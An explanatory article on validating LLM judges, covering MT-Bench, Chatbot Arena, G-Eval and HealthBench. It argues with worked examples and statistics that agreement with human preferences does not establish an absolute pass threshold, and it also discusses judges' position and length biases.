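# LLM Judges and Absolute Quality Thresholds: What MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, G-Eval and Expert-Written Rubrics Validate

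## What model judges measure, and how they are checked

A model judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's answer. Developers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The best-known evidence for trusting model judges is their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 and human voters preferred the same answer in 85% of paired comparisons, excluding ties.

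Suppose a developer has built a chatbot for health questions and must decide whether its answers are good enough to release. The developer knows only that an LLM judge agrees with people 85% of the time about which of two answers is better. Such decisions can affect many people. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, write that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a smaller product, an AI dental hygiene coach whose evaluators had to screen judges without reference labels.

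The 85% figure applies to choices between answers. But the decision to release depends on how many answers a competent clinician would accept, and on whether the judge can identify the ones a clinician would not.

### The forms a judgement can take

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever. Answer A recommends fluids and rest in two curt lines. Answer B gives the same advice in a longer, warmer reply. Neither mentions that a fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. A judge that compares the two will probably pick B, and so will most people. A judge that scores B on its own, from 1 to 10, might give it a 7. A judge that checks B against the criterion "tells the parent to seek urgent care" should return "not met".

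Zheng and colleagues call choosing between two answers pairwise comparison and scoring one answer single-answer grading. They also tried showing the judge a reference solution, which changes the judge's input but not the form of its output. Scores can be converted into choices by picking the answer with the higher score, but a preference for B over A doesn't give either answer a score. They used this conversion to compare their scoring judge with human votes. They also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than choices if the judge model changed.

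Judges usually give verdicts on a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call so that the judge's impression of one quality does not affect its verdict on another. The judge may answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Criteria may be marked as met or not met, or graded using ordered levels or unordered categories. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults. The final score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight, limited to the range 0 to 1. If urgent care has weight 5, asking about other symptoms 2 and plain language 1, an answer that meets only the last two scores 3/8, or about 0.38. Combining the verdicts produces a score again, so someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

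Four instruments have shaped how researchers check model judges, and each uses a different kind of human judgement. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' choices on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with the votes of 58 labellers, mostly graduate students. On Chatbot Arena, a public platform, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer, and researchers checked judges against those votes. G-Eval scores one text at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tested in *G-EVAL* whether its scores rose and fell with human ratings of summaries and dialogue replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians. HealthBench's developers compared its model grader's decisions on whether each criterion was met with physicians' own decisions.

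### Threshold and pass mark

Whether a 7 is enough for answer B depends on a threshold and a pass mark, which are easy to confuse. The threshold is the level of quality that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. It can be stated in words, for example that a parent who follows the answer will not delay care the baby needs. The pass mark is the score chosen to represent that level on a particular scale, such as 8 out of 10.

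Educational testing calls the two sides of this distinction the performance standard and the passing score. *Module 18 Standard setting* (2025), a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), quotes the psychometrician Michael Kane's definition of the performance standard as "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose". In The Bar Examiner (2002), Kane showed that either one can be uncertain. People may agree that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, which makes the standard fairly clear, but they may still disagree about the passing score: the distance, the speed and the weight of the person. For a high school mathematics test, the standard is unclear because no particular task in later life determines how much mathematics is enough. Kane thought an unclear standard was the more serious problem because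 it leaves no basis for even an approximate passing score.

He also gave an example of how moving a pass mark can change results by itself. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered its cut-off for being overweight from a body mass index of 28 to 25, which reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight though their weight had not changed. Lowering the pass mark for a chatbot can likewise raise its pass rate sharply if many of its scores are close to the mark.

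Changing the model judge can also change the pass rate, even when the pass mark stays the same. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, had two alternate judges score the same work as its regular judge. Both were more lenient by a roughly constant amount, but they ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. Switching to either alternate judge would therefore barely affect the ranking, but the same pass mark would represent a lower level of quality.

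### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so whether a judge is valid depends on how its scores are interpreted or used. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) take this view from educational and psychological testing and apply it to machine-learning benchmarks. They also discuss a rival account, which treats validity as a property of the measuring instrument, and regard the two as complementary. Under their approach, researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit that evidence.

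A judge that is valid for ranking chatbots may not be valid for passing them, even with the same prompt. To infer that people would prefer this chatbot to last year's, the developer needs the judge's choices to match people's choices on questions like these, and the 85% figure is evidence that they do. To infer that 97% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, the developer needs clinicians to have said what counts as acceptable, a pass mark that corresponds to what they said, and a judge that rarely passes an answer that falls short. The 85% figure does not establish any of these three conditions.

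*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, ties validation to the full combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and cut-off. Agreement or correlation does not calibrate a numeric score or a new cut-off, so a developer who raises the pass mark from 7 to 8 needs new evidence even if nothing else has changed.

A judge can be consistent without being valid. One that always chose the answer shown first, for example, would repeat its verdicts perfectly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that nearly always repeated their own verdicts while clearly favouring answers in one position. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that three model judges agreed with each other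 on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average. Because the annotators hardly agreed with each other, their average is a noisy standard, which weakens this evidence against the judges.

### What the statistics count

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Suppose clinicians read 100 of the chatbot's answers and accept 90. A judge that passes every answer without reading it agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time but catches none of the ten they rejected.

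Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

A second judge reads the answers and passes 81 of the 90 acceptable ones and 2 of the 10 unacceptable ones. Its raw agreement is 89%, one percentage point lower than that of the judge that reads nothing. Its false pass rate, the share of unacceptable answers that it passes, is 2 in 10. Its false fail rate, the share of acceptable answers that it fails, is 9 in 90.

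Macro F1 is the usual statistic for verdicts on criteria. For each verdict, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the items that correctly received that verdict, FP the items that received it wrongly, and FN the items that should have received it but did not. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. The judge that reads has an F1 of 0.94 on "pass" and 0.59 on "fail", so its macro F1 is 0.76.

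| | Passes everything, 90 of 100 acceptable | Reads the answers, 90 of 100 acceptable | Same reading judge, 50 of 100 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| False pass rate | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| False fail rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The last two columns describe one judge with constant error rates. Only the mix of answers differs, yet raw agreement, kappa and macro F1 all change. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because it is less sensitive to such imbalance than raw agreement. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that macro F1 is still sensitive to it. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of acceptable answers the judge passes and the share of unacceptable answers it fails. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both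 columns and 0.5 for the judge that passes everything.

The choice of metric can change which judge a developer picks. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a policy. Judge A missed 20 of the violations and Judge B missed 36, but B raised about half as many false alarms. B scored higher on accuracy and macro F1, while A scored higher on balanced accuracy. Reporting both error rates is safest, because balanced accuracy weights them equally and a health developer may well fear a false pass more than a false fail.

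Verdicts are often lopsided. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed, 77% of physicians' verdicts were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of them, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44, compared with 0.709 for HealthBench's grader.

Kappa also needs careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Their 85% excludes comparisons that humans called ties, while their kappa seems to count a tie as a third label. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. In the study of human rights cases, nearly every rating was at the top of the scale, so chance alone would have produced much of the agreement. *Judging the Judges* (2024) adds that kappa's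 chance term adjusts for average differences between raters, which a check on a judge is meant to reveal.

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters' scores put the same answers in the same order. Suppose physicians score five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the judge scores them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The order is identical, so both common versions, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, equal 1. With a pass mark of 6, however, the physicians pass one answer and the judge passes four. Rao and Callison-Burch found a milder version of this problem with a Gemini judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores but were on average 0.17 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

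None of these statistics has a set value that counts as sufficient, so researchers tend to base one on human performance. In *MA-Bench*, two experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.43, which the paper treats as the ceiling for a judge. A judge could exceed that figure, however, because the paper compares judges with the experts' majority verdict, which is more stable than any single expert's. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians mark 159 responses and compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements. The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' values or if its confidence interval included their mean. With only three physicians, the lower quartile is close to the lowest physician's value. A grader that meets this standard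 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but its macro F1 does not show how many of its errors are false passes.

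## Why agreement on the better answer does not locate a threshold

The argument runs as follows.

1. Which of two answers people prefer depends only on the difference in quality between them.
2. Adding the same amount to every answer's quality leaves all the differences as they were, so it changes no preference.
3. Whether an answer is acceptable depends on its own quality, so adding the same amount to every answer can turn unacceptable answers into acceptable ones.
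4. A set of preferences, however large, therefore fits any position of the threshold.

This is an old point in the study of choice. *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory*, from a textbook on travel modelling, explains that utility has no absolute zero and only differences matter. Bockenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, makes the same point about attitudes, noting that people may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive. In the fever example, people might prefer the longer, warmer answer B to answer A by the same margin if both told the parent to seek urgent care.

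### The constant that cancels

The usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer i a quality q_i and sets the probability that it beats answer j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j)))

An answer that is better by 1 on this scale wins about 73% of the time, whether the two qualities are 2 and 3 or 8 and 9. Adding a constant c to both qualities gives

(q_i + c) − (q_j + c) = q_i − q_j

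and the probability stays the same. Because c cancels in every comparison, it also cancels in the likelihood of the whole dataset. More votes make the estimated gaps more precise but reveal nothing about c.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set one model's leaderboard score to 0 by convention, since shifting every score by the same amount leaves the win probabilities unchanged. They chose comparisons over absolute scores because it is hard to hold many different users to one grading rubric.

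*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the Bradley–Terry assumption of one score per model fails on Arena when the models compared resemble each other. This distorts the estimated gaps between models but does not supply a zero point. It would be a more serious problem for the argument if preferences depended on the quality of the answers as well as the difference between them, for instance if people could tell bad answers apart more easily than good ones. Choice rates would then contain some information about quality level, but someone would still have to establish the level at which answers become acceptable. Bockenholt describes three methods that may recover the zero point, so the argument applies only to comparisons taken alone.

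### Six answers and two judges

Suppose six answers have true qualities of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the pass mark is 5, so three should pass. A lenient judge scores every answer 2 points too high, and a strict judge scores every answer 2 points too low.

| | Scores, worst answer to best | Answers passed | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | – | – |
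| Lenient judge | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict judge | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Six answers make 15 pairs, and both judges pick the better answer in every pair. But each judge misclassifies two answers. A developer would report a pass rate of 83% using the lenient judge and 17% using the strict one, when the true rate is 50%.

Correlation with human scores does not expose the problem either. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, but only as deviations from their mean:

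r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Pearson correlation stays the same when a judge's scores change from x to ax + b, with a positive, because subtracting the mean removes b, and a cancels between the numerator and denominator. Both judges in the table therefore have a Pearson correlation of 1 with true quality. So does a judge that scores the six answers 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5, and passes them all. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screens judges using Pearson correlation and then Cohen's kappa. The second step can detect a shift in scores, because kappa depends on whether the judge and the human gave the same score.

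Real judges also differ in severity, as the two lenient alternates in *MA-Bench* did, and they may stretch the scale as well as shift it. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with a human who rated 20 pairs of programs, each made up of raw decompiler output and a version that a language model had cleaned up. The two raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the judge's scores showed a gap between raw and cleaned-up code 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, the study could not determine which of them was wrong. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), human and judge scores often followed the same order across metrics but differed in value. That paper also cites a study of essay marking in which both people and models ranked essays more reliably than they scored them against a fixed standard.

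If a judge's shift is the same for every answer, moving the pass mark corrects it. The lenient judge needs a mark of 7 and the strict one a mark of 3. But we cannot tell from preferences which mark a judge needs, and there may be no single mark that works. People normally compare two answers to the same question, so a judge may be lenient on one question and strict on another without getting any comparison wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training language models on preferences, states this formally. Two scoring functions r and r′ are equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and f depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict identical preferences, so preferences determine the scores for each prompt only up to an unknown constant.

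Suppose a judge adds 2 points to answers about fever and subtracts 2 points from answers about medication. An unacceptable fever answer with a true quality of 4 scores 6, and an acceptable medication answer with a true quality of 6 scores 4. Any pass mark low enough to accept the medication answer also accepts the fever answer.

### When voters' standards moved and their ranking did not

Human votes on Chatbot Arena show that preferring one answer to another is different from finding it good enough. Voters can choose an answer, declare a tie, or judge absolute quality by pressing a button marked "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model that last vote by giving each voter a personal threshold. The voter presses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below it.

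The study covers 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the 2024 part of the data it rose by about 14 points. In the same months, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (95% interval −1.9 to 1.9 points). A model judge checked only against which answer voters preferred would have looked about as good in August as in January, although voters were rejecting both answers from the same models far more often.

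Harder questions could explain part of the rise, and the public log doesn't include the prompt text needed to check. But the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for tags describing each prompt's difficulty, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Individual voters also became harsher over time. Their preferences showed little sign of this change, whether it came from higher thresholds or from looking more closely for flaws.

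### Scores that also predict preferences

A judge that scores answers one at a time has to place each one on the scale. If its scores predict people's choices, they track something people value, which may suggest that the scores are also at about the right level. For some judges they surely are. A prompt that describes what a 5 looks like, or training on human ratings, can give a score information about level.

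Correctly predicting which answer people prefer is not evidence that a judge sets the right quality threshold. A lenient judge and a strict judge, each scoring answers one at a time, can both predict every preference correctly. Because perfect agreement on pairs is equally likely with either judge, it does not favour one judge's threshold over the other's.

The ends of the scale limit how far a judge can shift its scores. If true qualities ran from 0 to 10, a judge that added 2 would have to give 10 to every answer above 8 and could no longer rank those answers. But a judge that reported 10 × √(q/10) for an answer of quality q would keep every answer in order and stay between 0 and 10, even though its score of 5 would correspond to a true quality of only 2.5. Asking people to compare answers to different questions would rule out some shifts that vary by question, but not a shift common to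 all questions.

Reward models, which developers train to score answers for use in further training, are the clearest example. Most learn only from comparisons, by fitting the differences between scores to people's choices. Such a model gives every answer a score and may predict preferences well, but the deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it is "not an absolute measurement device".

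### Comparing with an answer of known standing

A comparison can locate a threshold if people have already decided where one of the answers stands relative to it. Suppose clinicians decide that the answer with true quality 5 is just good enough. The lenient judge gives it 7 and the strict judge gives it 3. If each judge passes the answers that it scores at least as high as this reference, both pass exactly the three answers that are good enough. The constant cancels as before, but here that helps because the judge's severity no longer affects which answers pass.

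Comparing answers with a reference can locate a threshold if clinicians have judged the reference in absolute terms and found it just acceptable. Beating a poor reference doesn't show that an answer is acceptable, and an answer can lose to an excellent reference and still be acceptable. This matters when the reference is a professional's own work, as in the GDPval benchmark. Because a judge can be more lenient on some questions than others, each question needs its own reference. Even then, a warm and thorough answer that fails to mention urgent care might beat the reference if the judge lets its strengths outweigh the omission.

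Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, put the threshold itself among the options. Their labeller chooses one of the answers or rejects them all, and the score of an answer is

R(x, y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all)

Rho and Lee treat an answer as acceptable if its score is above 0, which means the labeller is more likely to choose it than to reject every answer. This makes zero a meaningful threshold, which can differ from prompt to prompt as a labeller's standards do. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training.

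References can also correct scores after a judge has given them. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a small set of human-scored answers to map a judge's scores onto the human scale, matching scores by their position in each distribution. In the six-answer example, the lenient judge's 7 and the human 5 are both the fourth-lowest score, so the method would treat them as equal. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used other unchanged models as references for voters' standards. When they subtracted the drift measured on pairs that did not involve a given model, the average rise in that model's "both are bad" share fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This correction holds the standard steady over time, but it doesn't show that the original standard was right.

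### Decisions that need only a ranking

A developer choosing which of two chatbot versions to keep running needs to know which is better, and preference agreement is good evidence for that. Training can also work without absolute scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that scoring functions differing only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal model under the usual training objective, so not knowing those constants does no harm there.

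A ranking can also change little when many of the comparisons behind it are unreliable. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six models compared pairs from 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the order of the two texts was reversed, Gemma-3-4B kept its choice in only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%. Yet the rankings built from their choices had similar correlations with the teachers' ranking, 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was least consistent on texts of similar difficulty, keeping its choice in 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the furthest quarter. The Bradley–Terry model gives close pairs nearly even odds, and a mistake on one barely moves the ranking. Close pairs matter much more when one of the texts is a reference at the threshold, because the pass rate then depends on the borderline cases.

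Best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, requires a threshold as well as a ranking, because the user needs an acceptable answer and the best of N may not be one. Rho and Lee simulated this with movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen reviews improved. But the number of unacceptable reviews that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210, because choosing the highest score also favours reviews that the reward model overestimates. Raising the threshold as N grew, and withholding reviews that scored below it, cut the number to 63.

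### Comparing judges whose thresholds can move

The cut-off that turns a judge's graded scores into verdicts also affects how good the judge looks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures the quality it is meant to measure. Invariance, S, is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, such as a formatting change. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that should change it. The judges in the study assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, so changing "some" to "all" should matter. Three human annotators decided which edits mattered.

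Moving the cut-off usually trades S against R, so each judge traces a curve, which the paper calls its validity frontier. Comparing two judges at their default settings therefore compares arbitrary points on two different curves. Suppose Judge 1 can reach any combination in which S and R add up to 1, while Judge 2's S is 0.05 higher at every value of R. Judge 2 is the better instrument throughout. But if the default settings give R = 0.9 for Judge 1 and R = 0.1 for Judge 2, comparing R alone makes Judge 1 look nine times as sensitive and hides the fact that it also changes its verdict after 90% of harmless edits.

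The paper therefore compares judges at matched invariance. Seven judges gave graded scores, and each had its own cut-off, chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above. The cut-offs ranged from 0.25 to 3.25, so a shared one would have put the judges at quite different points on their curves. S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that called for a change. Some of the low R may reflect coarse scoring, since a judge can detect a change and still give the same grade.

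The lenient and strict judges in the six-answer example differ in the same way. At a pass mark of 5 they make opposite errors, but each has a pass mark at which it makes none, so neither is the better judge. A developer choosing between judges should compare them over a range of pass marks, while one deciding whether to release a chatbot needs the error rates at the pass mark in use.

### What a direct test needs

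In a direct test, qualified people first label individual answers acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the judge's scores. For the health chatbot, these would be clinicians. The developer fixes the judge's prompt, model version and pass mark, runs the judge on the same answers, and counts its false passes and false fails.

The test also needs enough answers near the boundary. Both judges in the example are right about the answers with true quality 2 and 7, and all their mistakes fall between 3 and 6. Both would get a perfect result on a test set of only terrible and excellent answers.

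A random sample may also contain too few unacceptable answers to show how often a judge passes them. If clinicians reject 10 of 100 answers, a judge with a false pass rate of 10% has a 35% chance of catching all ten. With 50 unacceptable answers, the chance of catching them all falls to about 0.5%. Developers can deliberately collect additional rare and borderline answers, as long as they weight the results to match the mix users see when estimating overall rates.

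*Dear Algo* describes a test of this kind at Meta, for a judge that decides whether a post matches what a user asked to see. The judge had rated 48,876 request–post pairs and found only 2,212 of them irrelevant. The researchers drew 90 pairs rated irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant, and had people label them without seeing the judge's ratings. Of the posts the judge had rated relevant, 94.4% were also relevant by the human labels, with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%. That figure is the precision of the judge's passes. The false pass rate can't be calculated from precision alone, because it also depends on how many unsuitable posts the judge rejected.

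Human annotators agreed unanimously on only 118 of the 300 pairs. Another rater settled 178 disagreements, and four pairs lacked enough evidence to label. If qualified people split this often over borderline answers, some of a judge's apparent errors will reflect disagreement about where the threshold lies, so a direct test should report the experts' agreement alongside the judge's error rates.

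## Agreement with human preferences: MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human voters, and their study is the source of the claim that model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. They wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, maths and coding. One question is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up is to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 labellers saw answers from two unnamed models at a time and chose the better answer, casting about 3,000 votes in total. For Chatbot Arena, the researchers sampled another 3,000 votes from the 30,000 that users cast in the platform's first month.

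GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. The researchers counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times, and treated a changed verdict as a tie. The table shows the results for the first turn of MT-Bench and for Arena, with the number of votes in brackets.

| | Without ties (chance 50%) | With ties (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 choosing, against humans | 85% (859) | 66% (1,343) |
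| MT-Bench: GPT-4 scoring, against humans | 85% (739) | 60% (1,280) |
| MT-Bench: humans against each other | 81% (479) | 63% (721) |
| Arena: GPT-4 choosing, against voters | 87% (1,944) | 64% (3,066) |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 choosing, against voters | 83% (1,567) | 54% (3,061) |
| Arena: Claude-v1 choosing, against voters | 84% (1,475) | 53% (3,062) |

### What the 85% leaves out

To get the figures without ties, the researchers dropped every comparison that GPT-4 or the human called a tie, or on which GPT-4 changed its verdict. That removed 484 of the 1,343 MT-Bench votes and 1,122 of the 3,066 Arena votes, more than a third of each. GPT-4 and the human can agree on such a comparison only if both end up with a tie. Judging by the published percentages, this happened in about a third of the dropped MT-Bench votes and a quarter of the dropped Arena votes, while in the rest only one of them picked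 a winner.

Excluding ties makes weaker judges look closer to GPT-4. On Arena, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 trail GPT-4 in agreement with humans by 10 and 11 points when ties are included, but come within four points when ties are excluded. The two weaker judges gave fewer clear verdicts, so excluding ties removed about half of their comparisons, compared with 37% of GPT-4's.

Two answers that share a serious fault may well be judged a tie. If both answers about the feverish baby were equally warm and neither mentioned urgent care, many labellers would call them equal, and the comparison would not count towards the 85%. Arena voters could press "both are bad", but Zheng and colleagues merged those votes with ordinary ties when they trained a small judge, Vicuna-13B, on 20,000 Arena votes. With ties excluded, the trained judge agreed with voters 85.5% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4, even though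 its training labels did not distinguish two bad answers from two good ones.

GPT-4 can agree with humans more often (85%) than humans agree with each other (81%) without being a better judge than a person, because a judge gains by siding with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). The researchers therefore also calculated how often individual humans agreed with the majority vote, as a ceiling for any judge. GPT-4 fell 5 points short of the 90% ceiling without ties and 15 points short of the 81% ceiling with them. Both ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because a person's own vote seems to count towards the majority.

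When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeller its written reasoning. Labellers found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake in their own judgment. But the researchers didn't show them an equally fluent argument for the other answer, so the result may reflect how persuasive GPT-4 was rather than how often it was right.

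### Scores turned into choices

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers one at a time from 1 to 10. In the prompt, they asked it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but did not describe what an answer worth 5 or 8 would look like. To check the scores, the researchers converted them into choices between answers and compared those choices with human votes.

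The conversion discards the level of the scores. No labeller scored an answer out of 10 or said whether it was acceptable, so the study had no human ratings to compare the level with. The 85% in the second row of the table is therefore evidence that GPT-4's scores put answers to the same question in roughly the right order.

MT-Bench results circulate as scores out of 10. The paper reports averages of 8.99 for GPT-4, 7.94 for GPT-3.5, 6.39 for Vicuna-13B and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B. The human votes support this ranking, but a stricter judge could have given the four models 6, 5, 4 and 1 and matched the votes just as well. The votes therefore don't show that 7.94 is a good mark or 6.39 a bare pass, as a reader might assume.

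When GPT-4 scored two answers without seeing them together, it gave the higher score to the answer it chose in a direct comparison 97% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers inferred that GPT-4 has a "relatively stable internal rubric". The result supports this inference, because if GPT-4's standard had varied much from one answer to the next, its scores would often have disagreed with its choices.

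The evidence is weaker on close pairs. With ties included, the two methods agreed only 70% of the time, so they often differed over whether there was a winner. The evidence also doesn't show that GPT-4 was equally strict on different questions, since every comparison used two answers to the same question. And a rubric can be stable at the wrong level, as the lenient judge's was in the six-answer example.

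The researchers warn that absolute scores may fluctuate if the judge model changes, which is consistent with this inference. GPT-4 may apply one standard steadily while its successor applies another. The researchers did not test this warning, because they checked scores for answers graded one at a time only when GPT-4 was the judge.

### Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted

One small experiment in the same paper checked verdicts against the facts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct, a false pass. GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20. It failed 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, often because it copied a mistake from one of the answers. It failed 3 times when the researchers had it solve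 the problem separately and then put its solution in the prompt as a reference.

In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer accurate. When GPT-4 was given the same question without the two answers, it got $280.

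Another example was a logic puzzle that both models got wrong. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation. If a human had also preferred the clearer explanation, the comparison would have counted as a success for the judge, even though neither answer was acceptable.

Ten questions are too few for a precise error rate, and current models are much better at maths than GPT-4 was in 2023. But the experiment shows that a judge can agree well with human preferences while passing most wrong answers of a particular kind, and that telling the judge what a correct answer contains fixed the problem.

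### Position and length

Judges that compare answers may favour whichever comes first. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When a judge's verdict changed with the order, it nearly always favoured the answer shown first. The test was deliberately hard, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 98.8% of cases when it compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

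GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject, at 86% on maths and coding questions, 42% on writing questions and 36% on humanities questions. Despite its high consistency on maths, it accepted some wrong answers. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its overall consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same.

Position bias now varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was under 6 percentage points for 17 of the judges, but ranged from 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Scoring answers separately avoids position bias, but the scores then depend on how strict the judge is.

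The effect of length is harder to isolate because a longer answer may also be a better one. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in answer length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and concluded that length bias has largely faded under a standard comparison prompt. However, their measure does not hold content constant, so a preference for longer answers could be masked if those answers also tend to have more faults. Repeating the padding test on current judges would test for length bias more directly.

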